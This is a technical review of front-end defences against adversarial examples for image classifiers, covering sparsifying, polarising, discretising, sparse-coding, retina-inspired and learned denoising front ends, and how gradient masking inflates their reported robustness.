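Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the best attack on a linear classifier without a front end moves the score by about εμN, where μ is the average magnitude of the classifier's weights. Marzi and colleagues treat these weights as independent random draws with mean and median zero.

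An attacker who skips the front end still uses ε · sign(w), and the score moves by

ε · Σ (ψₖ · sign(w)) (ψₖ · w), summed over the K kept patterns

Multiplying out each product gives one term for every pair of pixels. Terms that pair two different pixels average to zero, because the weights are independent and have mean zero. Terms that pair a pixel with itself average μ times the square of the pattern's value there, and those squares add up to 1. Each kept pattern therefore contributes μ, and the distortion falls from εμN to about εμK, which is K/N of its original size.

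The front end protects less against an attacker who uses the full gradient than against one who ignores the front end. The gradient through the front end is Pw, so the full-gradient attack moves the score by ε‖Pw‖₁. Marzi and colleagues prove that the ratio of this shift to the undefended shift is at most K/N times some power of log N, provided the patterns are compact enough that ‖ψₖ‖₁ grows no faster than log N. In a hypothetical case with 784 pixels, 16 kept patterns and normally distributed weights, the attack that ignores the front end keeps K/N, or 2%, of its effect. The full-gradient attack keeps about 6% if each pattern covers its own nine pixels evenly, and about 14% if the patterns spread over the whole image.

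The least realistic assumption is that the weights are random. A classifier trained on sparsified images is likely to rely on the patterns that the front end keeps. If its weights lay entirely along those patterns, Pw would equal w and the front end would not reduce the perturbation's effect on the classifier's output.

The linear experiments suggest that trained weights are not that unfavourable. Marzi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then retrained it with a front end that kept 2% of each image's wavelet coefficients. The perturbation budget was 0.25 for pixels between −1 and 1, equivalent to 0.125 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. Without the front end, the attack cut accuracy from 98.20% to zero. With it, accuracy was 98.59% on clean images, 97.31% under an attack that ignored the front end and 94.62% under the full-gradient attack.

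When the front end kept more coefficients, the full-gradient attack did less damage than the attack that skipped the front end. The perturbation changed which coefficients were kept, so the attacker had computed the gradient for the wrong set. In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) found the same at large perturbation budgets, and made the attack effective again by repeatedly recomputing the kept set from the perturbed image.

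### What does not carry over to deep networks

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues extend the argument to piecewise linear networks by treating each rectified linear unit as a switch that is either on or off. While no switch flips, the score is w(x) · x − b(x), with weights and offset that depend on the current switch settings. If a perturbation e reaches the network, the score changes by

w(x+e) · e + [(w(x+e) − w(x)) · x − (b(x+e) − b(x))]

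The first term has the same form as for a linear classifier, so the K/N argument can apply to it if the local weights behave like random draws. The argument does not bound the terms in square brackets, which come from switches that flip.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that almost no switches flip during one small step of an iterative attack, but their proof relies on the strong assumption that each unit's bias is much larger than the unit's usual response to an image. Such a unit would be either on or off for nearly every image, and a network built from such units would be close to linear anyway. The theorem also covers only a single step, and flips can accumulate over many. In their measurements, few units flipped per step, but they noted that an attacker might do better by starting from a random point and flipping many switches at once.

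### Three ways to compute the sparsifier's gradient

They tested this on a four-layer network for all ten MNIST digits, with a budget of 0.2 and a front end that kept 3.5% of the coefficients. The front end lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 99.31% to 98.97%. They computed the front end's gradient in three ways:

- The identity treats the front end as if it changed nothing, so the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at the sparsified image.
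- Projection keeps only the part of that gradient along the coefficients that the front end currently keeps. This is the exact derivative as long as the kept set stays fixed.
- Iterated projection tries a step, checks which coefficients the front end would keep afterwards, and recomputes the step for that set, 20 times over.

The table gives the percentage of images the network still classified correctly. The "locally linear" attack follows the difference between a wrong class's score and the right class's score, using whichever wrong class has the largest effect.

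| Attack | No front end | Identity | Projection | Iterated projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.01 | 85.35 | 88.18 | 85.84 |
| Locally linear, one step | 28.43 | 82.02 | 86.08 | 78.27 |
| Iterative FGSM | 6.34 | 74.97 | 79.88 | 75.33 |
| Iterative locally linear | 7.36 | 76.00 | 77.27 | 74.38 |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 6.99 | 74.79 | 73.55 | not run |
| PGD, 100 random restarts | 5.12 | 64.62 | 65.48 | 61.04 |

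The exact derivative usually helped the attacker least of the three. In five of the six rows, the identity lowered accuracy further than projection did. One possible reason is that projection ignores the discarded coefficients, so it gives the attacker no gradient for pushing one of them into the kept set. But Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that the amount of change in the kept set under attack had almost the same distribution for images the network classified correctly and those it misclassified, so these changes may not explain much.

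The choice of gradient mattered less than the random restarts. Iterative FGSM and PGD differ mainly in where they start and how often. With the identity gradient, the restarts lowered accuracy from about 75% to 64.62%. Switching from the identity to iterated projection lowered accuracy under PGD by less than four more points.

Step size and step count made little difference once the attack could reach the edge of its budget. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues varied both for iterative FGSM with the identity gradient:

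| Number of steps | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.05 | Step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80.84 | 75.52 | 75.32 |
| 100 | 75.13 | 75.17 | 75.02 |
| 1,000 | 74.97 | 75.10 | 75.02 |

Only the top-left setting is clearly weaker. Its twenty steps of 0.01 add up to exactly 0.2, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. In all the other settings, accuracy levels off at about 75%. The PGD result shows that this figure is at least ten points above the network's true robust accuracy, though the plateau could easily be mistaken for it.

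*Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018), an earlier short workshop paper, reported a higher worst-case accuracy of 84.04% at a budget of 0.25, using one-step attacks and a different wavelet. The later evaluation's worst case was 61.04%, at a smaller budget. This is still well above the network's 5.12% without a front end, so the sparsifier probably does remove part of the perturbation. But these are 2018 results for a small network on an easy dataset, and they include no gradient-free attack.

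### Polarising the image before rounding

The sparsifier removes perturbations from the coefficients it discards but leaves them unchanged in those it keeps, a weakness that better tuning cannot fix. *Polarizing Front Ends for Robust CNNs* (2020), from the same group, proposes rounding the kept values as well.

Its front end applies a set of filters to the image and rounds each result to one of a few levels. A filter with weights w gives the value w · x, which the attacker can change by at most ε‖w‖₁. The rounded value therefore cannot change if, for every threshold c,

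|w · x − c| > ε‖w‖₁

If this holds for every filter at every position in the image, the front end's output is the same for all perturbations within the budget, so no attack within that budget can succeed, whatever gradients it uses. To guarantee this for a whole dataset, the filter outputs must form clusters more than 2ε‖w‖₁ apart, with the thresholds midway between them. An output inside the margin does not necessarily cause an error, since the classifier may tolerate a few changed values.

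Filters whose outputs avoid the margins are hard to find. The front end first divides each output by ‖w‖₁, so that outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the margin extends ε on each side of a threshold. For MNIST, with thresholds at ±0.5 and a perturbation budget of ε = 0.3, the outputs must avoid the intervals from −0.8 to −0.2 and from 0.2 to 0.8, which make up 60% of the range.

Training has three stages. The first penalises outputs near zero, where they cluster at the start, to spread them across the range. The second penalises outputs near the thresholds, to sort them into three groups around −1, 0 and 1. The third freezes the filters, inserts the rounding step and trains the classifier on the rounded values.

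In the tests, the attacks used the derivative of the identity function in place of the rounding step's derivative, which worked better for the attacker than the other substitutes tried. In the table, BIM is iterative FGSM run for 20 steps from the original image, while PGD ran for 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

| Dataset and budget | Defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
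| MNIST, 0.3 | None | 99.4 | 21.9 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| | Polarising front end | 99.1 | 93.2 | 86.5 | 70.8 |
| | Adversarial training | 97.5 | 93.1 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | None | 91.6 | 19.7 | 1.49 | 0.11 |
| | Polarising front end | 87.3 | 69.4 | 54.9 | 44.5 |
| | Adversarial training | 83.8 | 77.9 | 75.6 | 74.1 |

If the immunity condition held for every image, accuracy under attack would equal clean accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 70.8% under attack, so many outputs must have crossed a threshold. This was not apparent under FGSM, where the polarising front end matched adversarial training on MNIST. Under PGD, it was 16 points behind on MNIST and nearly 30 points behind on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

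The learned filters looked much like single pixels. This is probably because almost every pixel in a digit is close to black or white, while a filter that averages several pixels gives intermediate values at the edges of strokes. A front end that rounds single pixels is close to ordinary bit-depth reduction.

Photographs have no such easy solution. Bakiskan (2022), in *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning*, reports that on datasets like CIFAR-10 most filter outputs stay inside the margins around the thresholds, because small patches of these images vary so much. Bakiskan adds that a single layer of filters is inherently limited, that the training ignores dependence between the filters' outputs, and that rounding those outputs loses much information.

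### Why separation between pixel values matters

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, had already studied the single-pixel case in detail, with front ends that replace each pixel with the nearest entry in a fixed list of values or colours. They argue that this is unlikely to make a vulnerable classifier robust except on very simple data.

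The entries in a short list can be far apart, which makes it hard for an attacker to switch between them, but the front end then discards detail that the classifier needs. Lengthening the list preserves that detail but puts the entries close together and leaves many pixels near a boundary. Only data whose pixels already form a few distant clusters avoid both problems.

Chen and colleagues attacked these front ends using a smooth approximation of the rounding step, a weighted average of the listed values that gives the nearest value the most weight. The table shows their results for ordinarily trained networks with evenly spaced levels in each colour channel.

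| Dataset | Budget | Levels | Clean accuracy with front end | Under attack, no front end | Under attack, with front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2 | 98.76 | 0.00 | 75.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 2 | 77.18 | 0.00 | 38.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8 | 83.66 | 4.20 | 9.12 |
| German traffic signs | 8/255 | 8 | 95.06 | 7.83 | 18.28 |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 8 | 88.10 | 27.50 | 30.80 |

On MNIST, plain rounding to two levels did about as well as the polarising front end, though the two papers used different networks and the polariser was tested against an attack with more restarts. The method did poorly on photographs even when the list was chosen to suit the dataset, with 7.60% accuracy under attack using 300 colours picked for CIFAR-10.

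Retraining the classifier on the rounded images helped more than this table suggests. On CIFAR-10 with two levels, it raised accuracy under attack to 46.44%, a substantial gain, but the attack budget was 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, and clean accuracy fell from 95.01% to 80.38%. At 8/255, Chen and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network, and rounding to 16 levels raised its accuracy only from 45.50% to 47.11%.

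For MNIST, they could also prove robustness. They listed the values each pixel could round to after any permitted change, then ran the classifier on every combination of those values. If it classified every combination correctly, no attack within the budget could succeed on that image. With two levels and an adversarially trained classifier, this method certified 96.43% of test images at a budget of 0.1. The certified share fell to 24.96% at 0.2 and 4.31% at 0.3, almost entirely because there were too many combinations to check. These lower figures are therefore weak evidence of how many images an attacker could get misclassified.

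The certificate is the clearest evidence that a front end with a useless derivative can still give real protection, but that protection depends heavily on the data. In the median MNIST image, an attacker could change the levels of only about 47 of the 784 pixels. In the median CIFAR-10 image, the attacker could produce about 300²⁷⁶ different rounded images, as many as if 276 of the 1,024 pixels could each take any of the 300 available colours. Chen and colleagues plotted the colours in CIFAR-10 and found no clearly separated clusters.

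They expect the same argument to apply to front ends that work on patches instead of pixels. In principle, a good set of filters could still separate patches whose individual pixels overlap. The polarising front end was an attempt to learn such filters, but the attempt failed on CIFAR-10.

### A larger set of patterns

The group's next design replaced the learned filters with a much larger set of patterns. The version in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) compares each patch with every pattern, keeps the strongest few matches and reduces each to +1 or −1. Another version, in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), also drops some of the strongest matches at random.

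For CIFAR-10, the dictionary holds 500 patterns for patches of 4 by 4 pixels. A match is kept only if it exceeds a threshold larger than any change the attacker can make to it. The attacker therefore cannot turn a +1 into a −1, but can still remove a match or raise one that was too weak above the threshold. This is a weaker guarantee than the polariser's immunity condition, but it does not require the data to form clusters.

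Bakiskan tested the randomised version at 8/255. It classified 80.1% of clean images correctly and 61.3% under a white-box PGD attack that averaged gradients over the random choices, compared with 42% to 46% for the adversarially trained networks in the same comparison. Perturbations made on a different, adversarially trained network cut its accuracy further, to 57.8%. Bakiskan then built a substitute with the same front end, but trained the stage after it to reconstruct the image instead of to help the classifier. Perturbations made on this substitute cut accuracy to 39.5%.

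Attacks that used another network's gradients thus did more damage than the attack that used the defence's own, a standard sign of gradient masking. The white-box test had overestimated robust accuracy by at least 21 points. Bakiskan suggests that the reconstructed image guided the attacker better, and calls for more research on attacks adapted to new defences.

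## One filter attacked with and without its gradient: the retina experiment

The sparse-coding front end looked much weaker once Bakiskan attacked it with better gradients, but those gradients came from a separately trained substitute. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, which Yang Yue and colleagues released in April 2026, allows a more direct comparison. In its main experiments, the attacker used gradients from the classifier alone. In a later experiment, the attacker also computed gradients through the filter, and the attacks succeeded.

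### From photoreceptors to a filter

Gap junctions electrically connect neighbouring cells, including the photoreceptors that detect light in the retina. Current flows through them from the cell with higher voltage to the one with lower voltage. Cells lit by the same patch of light have similar signals but unrelated noise, so sharing current cancels much of the noise. *Electrical synapses for a pooling layer of the convolutional neural network* compares this to average pooling, in which a neural network replaces a group of values with their mean.

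In *A simple blind-denoising filter inspired by electrically coupled photoreceptors in the retina*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2018) turned this circuit into an image filter. They first simulated a 10 by 10 grid of biologically detailed photoreceptors. Each cell responded mainly to a small patch of the input, much like a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.74 cells but with heavier tails. The detailed model was too slow for large images, so they removed the ion channels and kept only the gap junctions, a passive leak and the current caused by light. On noisy photographs, the simpler filter beat a Gaussian blur on a measure of structural similarity for every type and level of noise they tried.

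The 2026 study calls the filter the G-filter and places it in front of a classifier. It simulates one photoreceptor per pixel, or 1,024 for a CIFAR-10 image. Each photoreceptor's voltage v follows

C · dv/dt = −g_leak · (v − E) + g_gap · Σ(vⱼ − v) + I(t)

- C is the capacitance, 30 picofarads, which determines how slowly the voltage responds to current.
- The leak term pulls the voltage towards E = −70 millivolts, with a conductance g_leak of 1.4 nanosiemens (nS).
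- The gap-junction term pulls it towards the voltages vⱼ of up to four neighbours. Its conductance g_gap is the filter's only adjustable setting, and the study examines 5 nS and 0.5 nS in detail.
- I(t) is the photocurrent, which is 40 picoamps in the dark. Light reduces it temporarily, by up to 15.7 picoamps for a white pixel.

The simulation covers 300 milliseconds, and the filter records each cell's largest absolute voltage during that time. It then subtracts the smallest of these values in the image from all of them and divides by their range, so the output again runs from 0 to 1.

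To make the filter easier to analyse, Yue's team rewrote it as a recurrent neural network, which applies the same operation repeatedly. They divided the 300 milliseconds into 600 steps of half a millisecond and computed each voltage from the voltages one step earlier. They called this network the Shallow Retina Block, or SRBlock. Its weights come from the circuit equation and stay fixed during training. Backpropagation can run from the classifier's loss through all 600 steps to the original pixels.

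### The attack that skips the filter

The filter handles a single channel, so Yue's team converted CIFAR-10 to greyscale. They filtered the images, saved them as floating-point numbers and trained three standard classifiers on them: ResNet50, VGG19 and Inception V3. FGSM had a budget of 0.015 (about 4/255), and PGD had a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) and took 30 steps of 0.0012.

According to the study's Methods section, the researchers fed clean images to the models to produce adversarial examples, then filtered those examples and measured the accuracy. This is the gray-box test of Guo and colleagues, in which the attacker never differentiates the filter. If the models were the classifiers trained on filtered images, the attacker also computed the gradient at the wrong input, a sharp image unlike any the classifier had seen in training.

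The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the classifiers still got right. For the last two columns, the researchers added salt-and-pepper noise to the training images before filtering them, setting random pixels to black or white. They did not add this noise to the test images.

| Network | FGSM, 0.015 | PGD, 0.03 | FGSM, noise training | PGD, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.94 | 47.52 | 75.71 | 83.09 |
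| VGG19 | 70.89 | 68.41 | 69.92 | 69.13 |
| Inception V3 | 56.04 | 43.61 | 79.44 | 84.98 |

The highest PGD figure, 84.98%, is far above the 55–61% that adversarially trained networks keep on colour CIFAR-10 at a similar budget. Yue's team also tested JPEG compression, three-bit rounding and an adversarially trained network, and report that the G-filter outperformed the other preprocessing methods. The comparison with adversarial training is uneven because the adversarially trained network has no front end, so attacks on it use its full gradient, while attacks on the G-filter don't use the full gradient.

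With the same filter throughout, noise training raised accuracy under PGD by 36 points for ResNet50 and 41 for Inception V3, but by less than one point for VGG19. ResNet50 and Inception V3 may have become more robust, or their own gradients may have become less useful for attacking the filtered system. We can't tell which from attacks that skip the filter.

### Why PGD did less damage with a larger budget

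After noise training, PGD did less damage than FGSM to ResNet50 and Inception V3, even though PGD had a perturbation budget of 0.03 and FGSM only 0.015. Every perturbation allowed at 0.015 is also allowed at 0.03, so the best attack at 0.03 must do at least as much damage as FGSM did. The noise-trained ResNet50's robust accuracy at 0.03 is therefore at most 75.71%, its accuracy under FGSM, and the PGD result is at least seven points too high.

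One likely reason is that iterative attacks often transfer less well. PGD adapts to the unfiltered classifier more closely than FGSM does, and some of that adaptation may be useless once the filter is added.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) measured this on ImageNet with two copies of Inception v3 that differed only in random initialisation and the order of training examples. At a budget of 16/255, 56–58% of the FGSM examples that fooled one copy also fooled the other, compared with 41–46% for iterative FGSM. They suggested that iterative methods overfit to the network they attack, but did not test this. But the iterative attack fooled the source network more often, which made up for most of the difference. Across all attacked images, the error rate on the other copy was 52% for FGSM and 50–51% for the iterative attack.

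The gap was much larger when something altered the images after the attack, as the G-filter does. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), by the same three researchers, tested adversarial images that had been printed and photographed with a phone. At 16/255, FGSM left the classifier with 36.3% accuracy on the digital images and 36.4% on the photographs. Under iterative FGSM, accuracy was 28.4% on the digital images but 49.0% on the photographs. The paper attributed the difference to the subtler perturbations that iterative methods produce. In separate tests, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the successful iterative examples, while FGSM examples were the most robust.

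In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal on CIFAR-10 with a fixed processing step in front of the classifier. They attacked a VGG16 network and tested the resulting images on classifiers that use histograms of edge directions. PGD was much stronger on VGG16 itself, leaving it about 1% accuracy, compared with 18% under FGSM. But FGSM did more damage in all 32 combinations of histogram settings and conventional classifiers. It also did more damage to AlexNet, an ordinary neural network, which kept about 77% accuracy under FGSM and 83% under PGD. They used only one source network and did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds, though a result this consistent is unlikely to be chance.

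The pattern extends beyond images. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports that in malware detection, FGSM transferred better than PGD from a neural network to a random forest. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025), more iterations made iterative FGSM transfer less well between audio-visual models.

PGD's settings in the retina study may also have weakened the attack. Its thirty steps add up to 0.036, so a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the 0.03 limit only if its gradient has the same sign in at least 28 steps. It moves further than FGSM's 0.015 only if the sign is the same in at least 22 steps. If the signs changed often during the attack, PGD may have altered many pixels less than FGSM did, despite its larger budget.

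None of this explains why the order reversed only after noise training. Before that training, PGD did more damage than FGSM to all three networks. Perhaps noise training made the classifier's gradient on sharp images less useful for attacking the filtered system, but the published accuracies don't show whether it did. Running both attacks at the same budget and measuring how much of each perturbation survives the filter would help separate the effect of transfer from the effect of PGD's settings.

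### Sending the gradient through the filter

Yue's team then joined the SRBlock to the classifier, backpropagated through both and used the resulting gradients in FGSM and PGD. Both attacks succeeded, and their adversarial noise resembled that from attacks on a network without a filter.

The main text gives no accuracies for these attacks and refers to a supplementary figure, so it shows that the filter can be beaten but not how much protection remains. Its description would fit a defence that kept 30% accuracy under PGD at 0.03 as well as one that kept none.

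The full-gradient attack also casts doubt on the study's geometric evidence. Yue's team had mapped the classifier's predictions on a plane through each test image. One axis followed the loss gradient, averaged over ten slightly noisy copies, and the other was perpendicular to it. With the G-filter, the correct predictions filled a closed, roughly circular region centred on the image, and no other defence produced such a region. The researchers suggested that the filter puts the image at the bottom of a deep well, which iterative attacks have difficulty escaping.

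The closed region no longer formed with gradients that had passed through the SRBlock. If the axes come from the gradient, as the Methods section describes, the two maps used the same filter and classifier and differed only in their directions. In that case, the closed region shows that the prediction changes in an unusual way along directions chosen without regard to the filter. It is not evidence of a barrier all around the image.

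A similar problem affects the results for DeepFool, an attack designed to find the smallest change that alters the prediction. It needed over ten times as many iterations against the G-filter as against the other defences, although the perturbations it found were only the second largest. DeepFool computed its steps from the classifier's gradient and used the filtered image only to decide when to stop. Each step is calculated to reach the classifier's decision boundary and overshoot it by 2%. Once the unfiltered image has just crossed that boundary, the next step is tiny, even if the filtered image is still far from misclassified. This mismatch probably explains at least part of the high iteration count.

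Yue's team concluded that gap junctions probably "mask the true gradient through nonlinear operations". Whether they do depends on where the filter is nonlinear.

### What the equations imply

The following analysis is derived here from the study's published equations and constants, and Yue's team does not report it. It uses the sign of the gap-junction term in the study's step-by-step update rule. The opposite sign appears in one place in the study and would push neighbouring voltages apart.

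In the dark, the leak and the photocurrent balance at −70 mV + 40 pA / 1.4 nS ≈ −41.4 mV, which is the study's starting voltage. Light can only lower the voltage from there. Let d be the size of that drop, p the pixel's brightness from 0 to 1, and h(t) the time course of the response to light, which rises to 1 after about 66 milliseconds and then declines. The circuit equation becomes

C · dd/dt = −g_leak · d + g_gap · Σ(dⱼ − d) + 15.7 pA · p · h(t)

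Every term on the right is proportional either to a voltage drop or to a pixel value. The voltage at any time step is therefore an affine function of the image, meaning a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Stacking 600 such steps keeps it affine, so up to this point the 600-layer network is no more nonlinear than a single matrix multiplication. Real photoreceptors have ion channels whose conductance changes with voltage, but the 2018 simplification removed them.

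The voltages are always negative, so taking the absolute value only reverses their sign and adds no nonlinearity. The remaining nonlinear operations are taking the peak over time and normalising the image.

The peak operation is not exactly linear because pixels peak at different times. The circuit responds more slowly to broad patterns than to fine ones. With 5 nS gap junctions, the response to a uniform change in brightness peaks at about 92 milliseconds and the response to a fine checkerboard at about 67. This agrees with the study's finding that 99.99% of the peaks fall between 60 and 120 milliseconds. Throughout that interval, the response to every spatial pattern stays above 80% of its maximum, so the exact timing makes little difference. A small perturbation may shift the time of a pixel's peak slightly, but the voltage curve is flat at its peak, so the shift has no first-order effect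 on the output.

Normalisation removes any change that brightens all pixels equally or scales their contrast. It also cancels the overall scale of the photocurrent, so it doesn't matter that the study gives two different values for it. Its derivative is well defined except when a different pixel becomes the brightest or darkest in the image. Neither operation has the flat steps of rounding or the rapid ripples that can make an exact gradient useless.

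The gap junctions do blur the image heavily, though. Suppose the light stays constant until the voltages settle. If the whole image brightens equally, neighbouring cells have the same voltage, no current flows between them, and the voltage drop is 15.7p/1.4. In a checkerboard pattern, each cell's four neighbours have changes of the opposite sign, so Σ(dⱼ − d) = −8d. The ratio of the checkerboard's strength to that of the uniform change is then

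1.4 / (1.4 + 8 × 5) ≈ 3.4%

The same calculation for other patterns gives the following strengths relative to a uniform change, before normalisation.

| Pattern | 5 nS gap junctions | 0.5 nS gap junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Wave repeating every 16 pixels | 65% | 95% |
| Wave repeating every 8 pixels | 32% | 83% |
| Wave repeating every 4 pixels | 12% | 58% |
| Alternating one-pixel stripes | 7% | 41% |
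| One-pixel checkerboard | 3% | 26% |

At 5 nS, about 10% of a cell's response comes from its own pixel. Each of the four nearest neighbours contributes 4%, and the remaining 74% comes from further away. Normalisation then stretches the blurred image back to its full range, which magnifies what remains of the perturbation. For example, if the blur has halved the image's range, a checkerboard of strength 0.03 reaches the classifier at about 0.002.

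The derivation also explains why Yue's team saw the gradient grow and then shrink during backpropagation through the steps where the voltages peak. Each pixel's gradient enters the recurrent network at the step where that pixel's voltage peaked, so the total grows as more pixels contribute. Further back, no more pixels contribute, and the leak and the gap junctions shrink the existing gradient. This does not block the attack, because the image feeds into every step. A pixel can therefore receive its gradient from the steps just before the peak, without the gradient having to pass back to the first step.

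### Blurring or nonlinearity

Blurring explains the results better than masking by nonlinear operations. The full-gradient attack differentiated through the peak and the normalisation and still succeeded, so those operations cannot have hidden the gradient very well. The attacker in the main experiments lacked the filter's gradient because those experiments did not compute it.

The damage from an attack that ignores the filter should then depend on how much of its perturbation is fine detail. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) cites evidence that adversarial perturbations may be concentrated in middle and high spatial frequencies, which the G-filter weakens most. As in the two-pixel example, an attacker who ignores an averaging front end uses much of the perturbation budget on patterns that never reach the classifier.

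The study's test of weaker gap junctions fits this account. At 0.5 nS, where the blur is much milder, the closed region did not appear for most test images. At 5 nS, the region formed over the first 60 milliseconds of the simulation, then stayed the same. By the derivation above, the blur builds up over the same period. Relative to a uniform change, the checkerboard's strength falls from over a quarter after 5 milliseconds to 9% after 20 and 4% after 60. This evidence isn't decisive, because weaker coupling also brings the pixels' peak times closer together, which makes the peak operation more nearly linear.

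Years earlier, an ordinary blur had produced the same contrast between the two kinds of attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined a defence that replaces each pixel with the mean of the 3 by 3 square around it. The blur removed FGSM examples and restored the correct label for 80% of low-confidence examples from a stronger, optimisation-based attack that did not account for the blur. When the attacker instead treated the blur as an extra convolutional layer at the start of the network and attacked the whole system, the adversarial examples were on average no farther from the original images than they were without the blur. The blur is milder than the G-filter, since it passes a checkerboard at 11% of full strength, but it is completely linear.

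Blurring can also give some real protection. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) found that smoothing the random filters inside a network made it significantly more robust to FGSM and PGD, though it limited PGD to two steps because longer attacks were too strong for a useful comparison. *Dithering Defense* (2026), which tests front ends for large vision models, found that classification behind a Gaussian blur lost only 2.4 percentage points when the attacker took the defence into account. How much a blur helps probably depends on its strength and on whether the classifier can work without fine detail.

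The G-filter's classifiers may still have relied on fine detail. The filter reduces a checkerboard to about 3% of its strength but doesn't erase it, and the researchers saved the filtered images without rounding. A classifier trained on those images could learn to amplify the faint fine patterns some thirtyfold, which would undo much of the blur and the protection it gave. That would also explain why the full-gradient noise looked like the noise for an unprotected network. Without this amplification, a gradient passed back through such a strong blur should give smoother, blotchier noise. This is a conjecture, and measuring the classifiers' sensitivity to different spatial frequencies would test it.

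A linear blur with the strengths in the table above would be the most useful control, but Yue's team did not compare the G-filter with a simple blur. If classifiers trained behind such a blur had similar accuracy under both kinds of attack, the peak and normalisation would have little to do with the result.

### Does it matter that the retina gets no feedback?

Yue's team point out that the cerebral cortex sends no feedback to the retina, and suggest that this may protect the visual system. They add that a real retina, with its ion channels, chemical synapses and complex wiring, is far more nonlinear than the SRBlock.

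The lack of feedback would protect the system only if the attacker had to get the gradient from the system itself. An attacker who can build a differentiable copy computes the gradient on the copy, then shows the finished image to the original. The SRBlock is such a copy of the G-filter. The G-filter is easy to copy because its equations are public and its only adjustable setting is the conductance, so an attacker who doesn't know that value can try several.

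Copying a living retina is much harder, and perturbations made on an imperfect copy might not work on the original. But a partial copy can still be useful. Adding the retina's uneven sampling of the visual field to ordinary networks has helped researchers make adversarial images that reduce the accuracy of people who see them only briefly. A real retina's extra nonlinearity might still make attacks harder, but experiments with the G-filter cannot show this because its designers removed the ion channels that would have made its voltages respond nonlinearly to light.

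## When the exact gradient misleads: a learned, differentiable front end

Attacks on the G-filter worked better when they computed the gradient through the filter. But Boytsov and colleagues trained a front end that defeats nearly all PGD attacks that use its exact gradient, even though that gradient is easy to compute and has no numerical faults. Attacks nearly always succeed if they ignore the front end when computing the gradient.

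### The front end and its training

The front end is DnCNN, a neural network originally designed to remove random noise from images. It is a stack of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, with rectified linear units and batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers. A skip connection carries the original image around the stack, so the layers only compute a correction to it. The network does no rounding and uses no randomness. Designers normally use skip connections and batch normalisation to stop gradients from vanishing or exploding, so masking would be unexpected here.

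Boytsov and colleagues put DnCNN in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the front end adversarially, using PGD to attack the whole system. They used an extremely small learning rate, around 10⁻⁶, and trained for at most about one epoch, or one pass through the training images. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually takes dozens of epochs. They adapted an earlier method and dropped its denoising-specific losses.

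They applied this recipe to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The classifiers included residual networks of several sizes and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The standard attack was full-gradient PGD with 50 steps and five random restarts.

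The table shows the percentage of images that systems with the front end still classified correctly. The final column shows results for a form of BPDA that replaces the front end's derivative with the identity function's. The figures come from the February 2024 version of the study and are based on samples of 500 CIFAR images or 200 ImageNet images. The 99% confidence intervals are mostly ±3 to 6 percentage points on CIFAR and up to ±10 on ImageNet.

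| Dataset and classifier | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | PGD with identity gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97 | 96 | 85 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68 | 65 | 48 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 84 | 80 | 59 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70 | 68 | 28 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
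| ImageNet, vision transformer | 82 | 79 | 48 | 21 | 62 | 0 |

PGD reduced the accuracy of all six classifiers to 1% or less when they had no front end. With the front end, it lowered accuracy by at most ten points on each of the 14 combinations of dataset and classifier Boytsov and colleagues tried. The attack with the identity gradient reduced accuracy to 3% or less on all 14, although it took only 10 steps per restart instead of 50.

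### Evidence that the front end masks gradients

Boytsov and colleagues give three reasons for attributing these results to gradient masking. For one, they raised the attack budget on CIFAR-10 to 1. Adversarially trained networks without a front end lost accuracy quickly as the budget grew, while those with the front end lost it much more slowly and still had accuracy above zero at a budget of 1. An attacker with that budget can replace the input with any image, so the gradient attack must have missed images that would have fooled the network.

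They also compared gradient attacks with attacks that use only the system's outputs. Finite-difference PGD estimates the gradient by changing some pixels slightly and measuring how the loss changes. It is normally weaker than PGD with exact gradients. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without a front end, it left 53% accuracy, while PGD with exact gradients left 42%. With the front end, finite-difference PGD left much lower accuracy than PGD with exact gradients.

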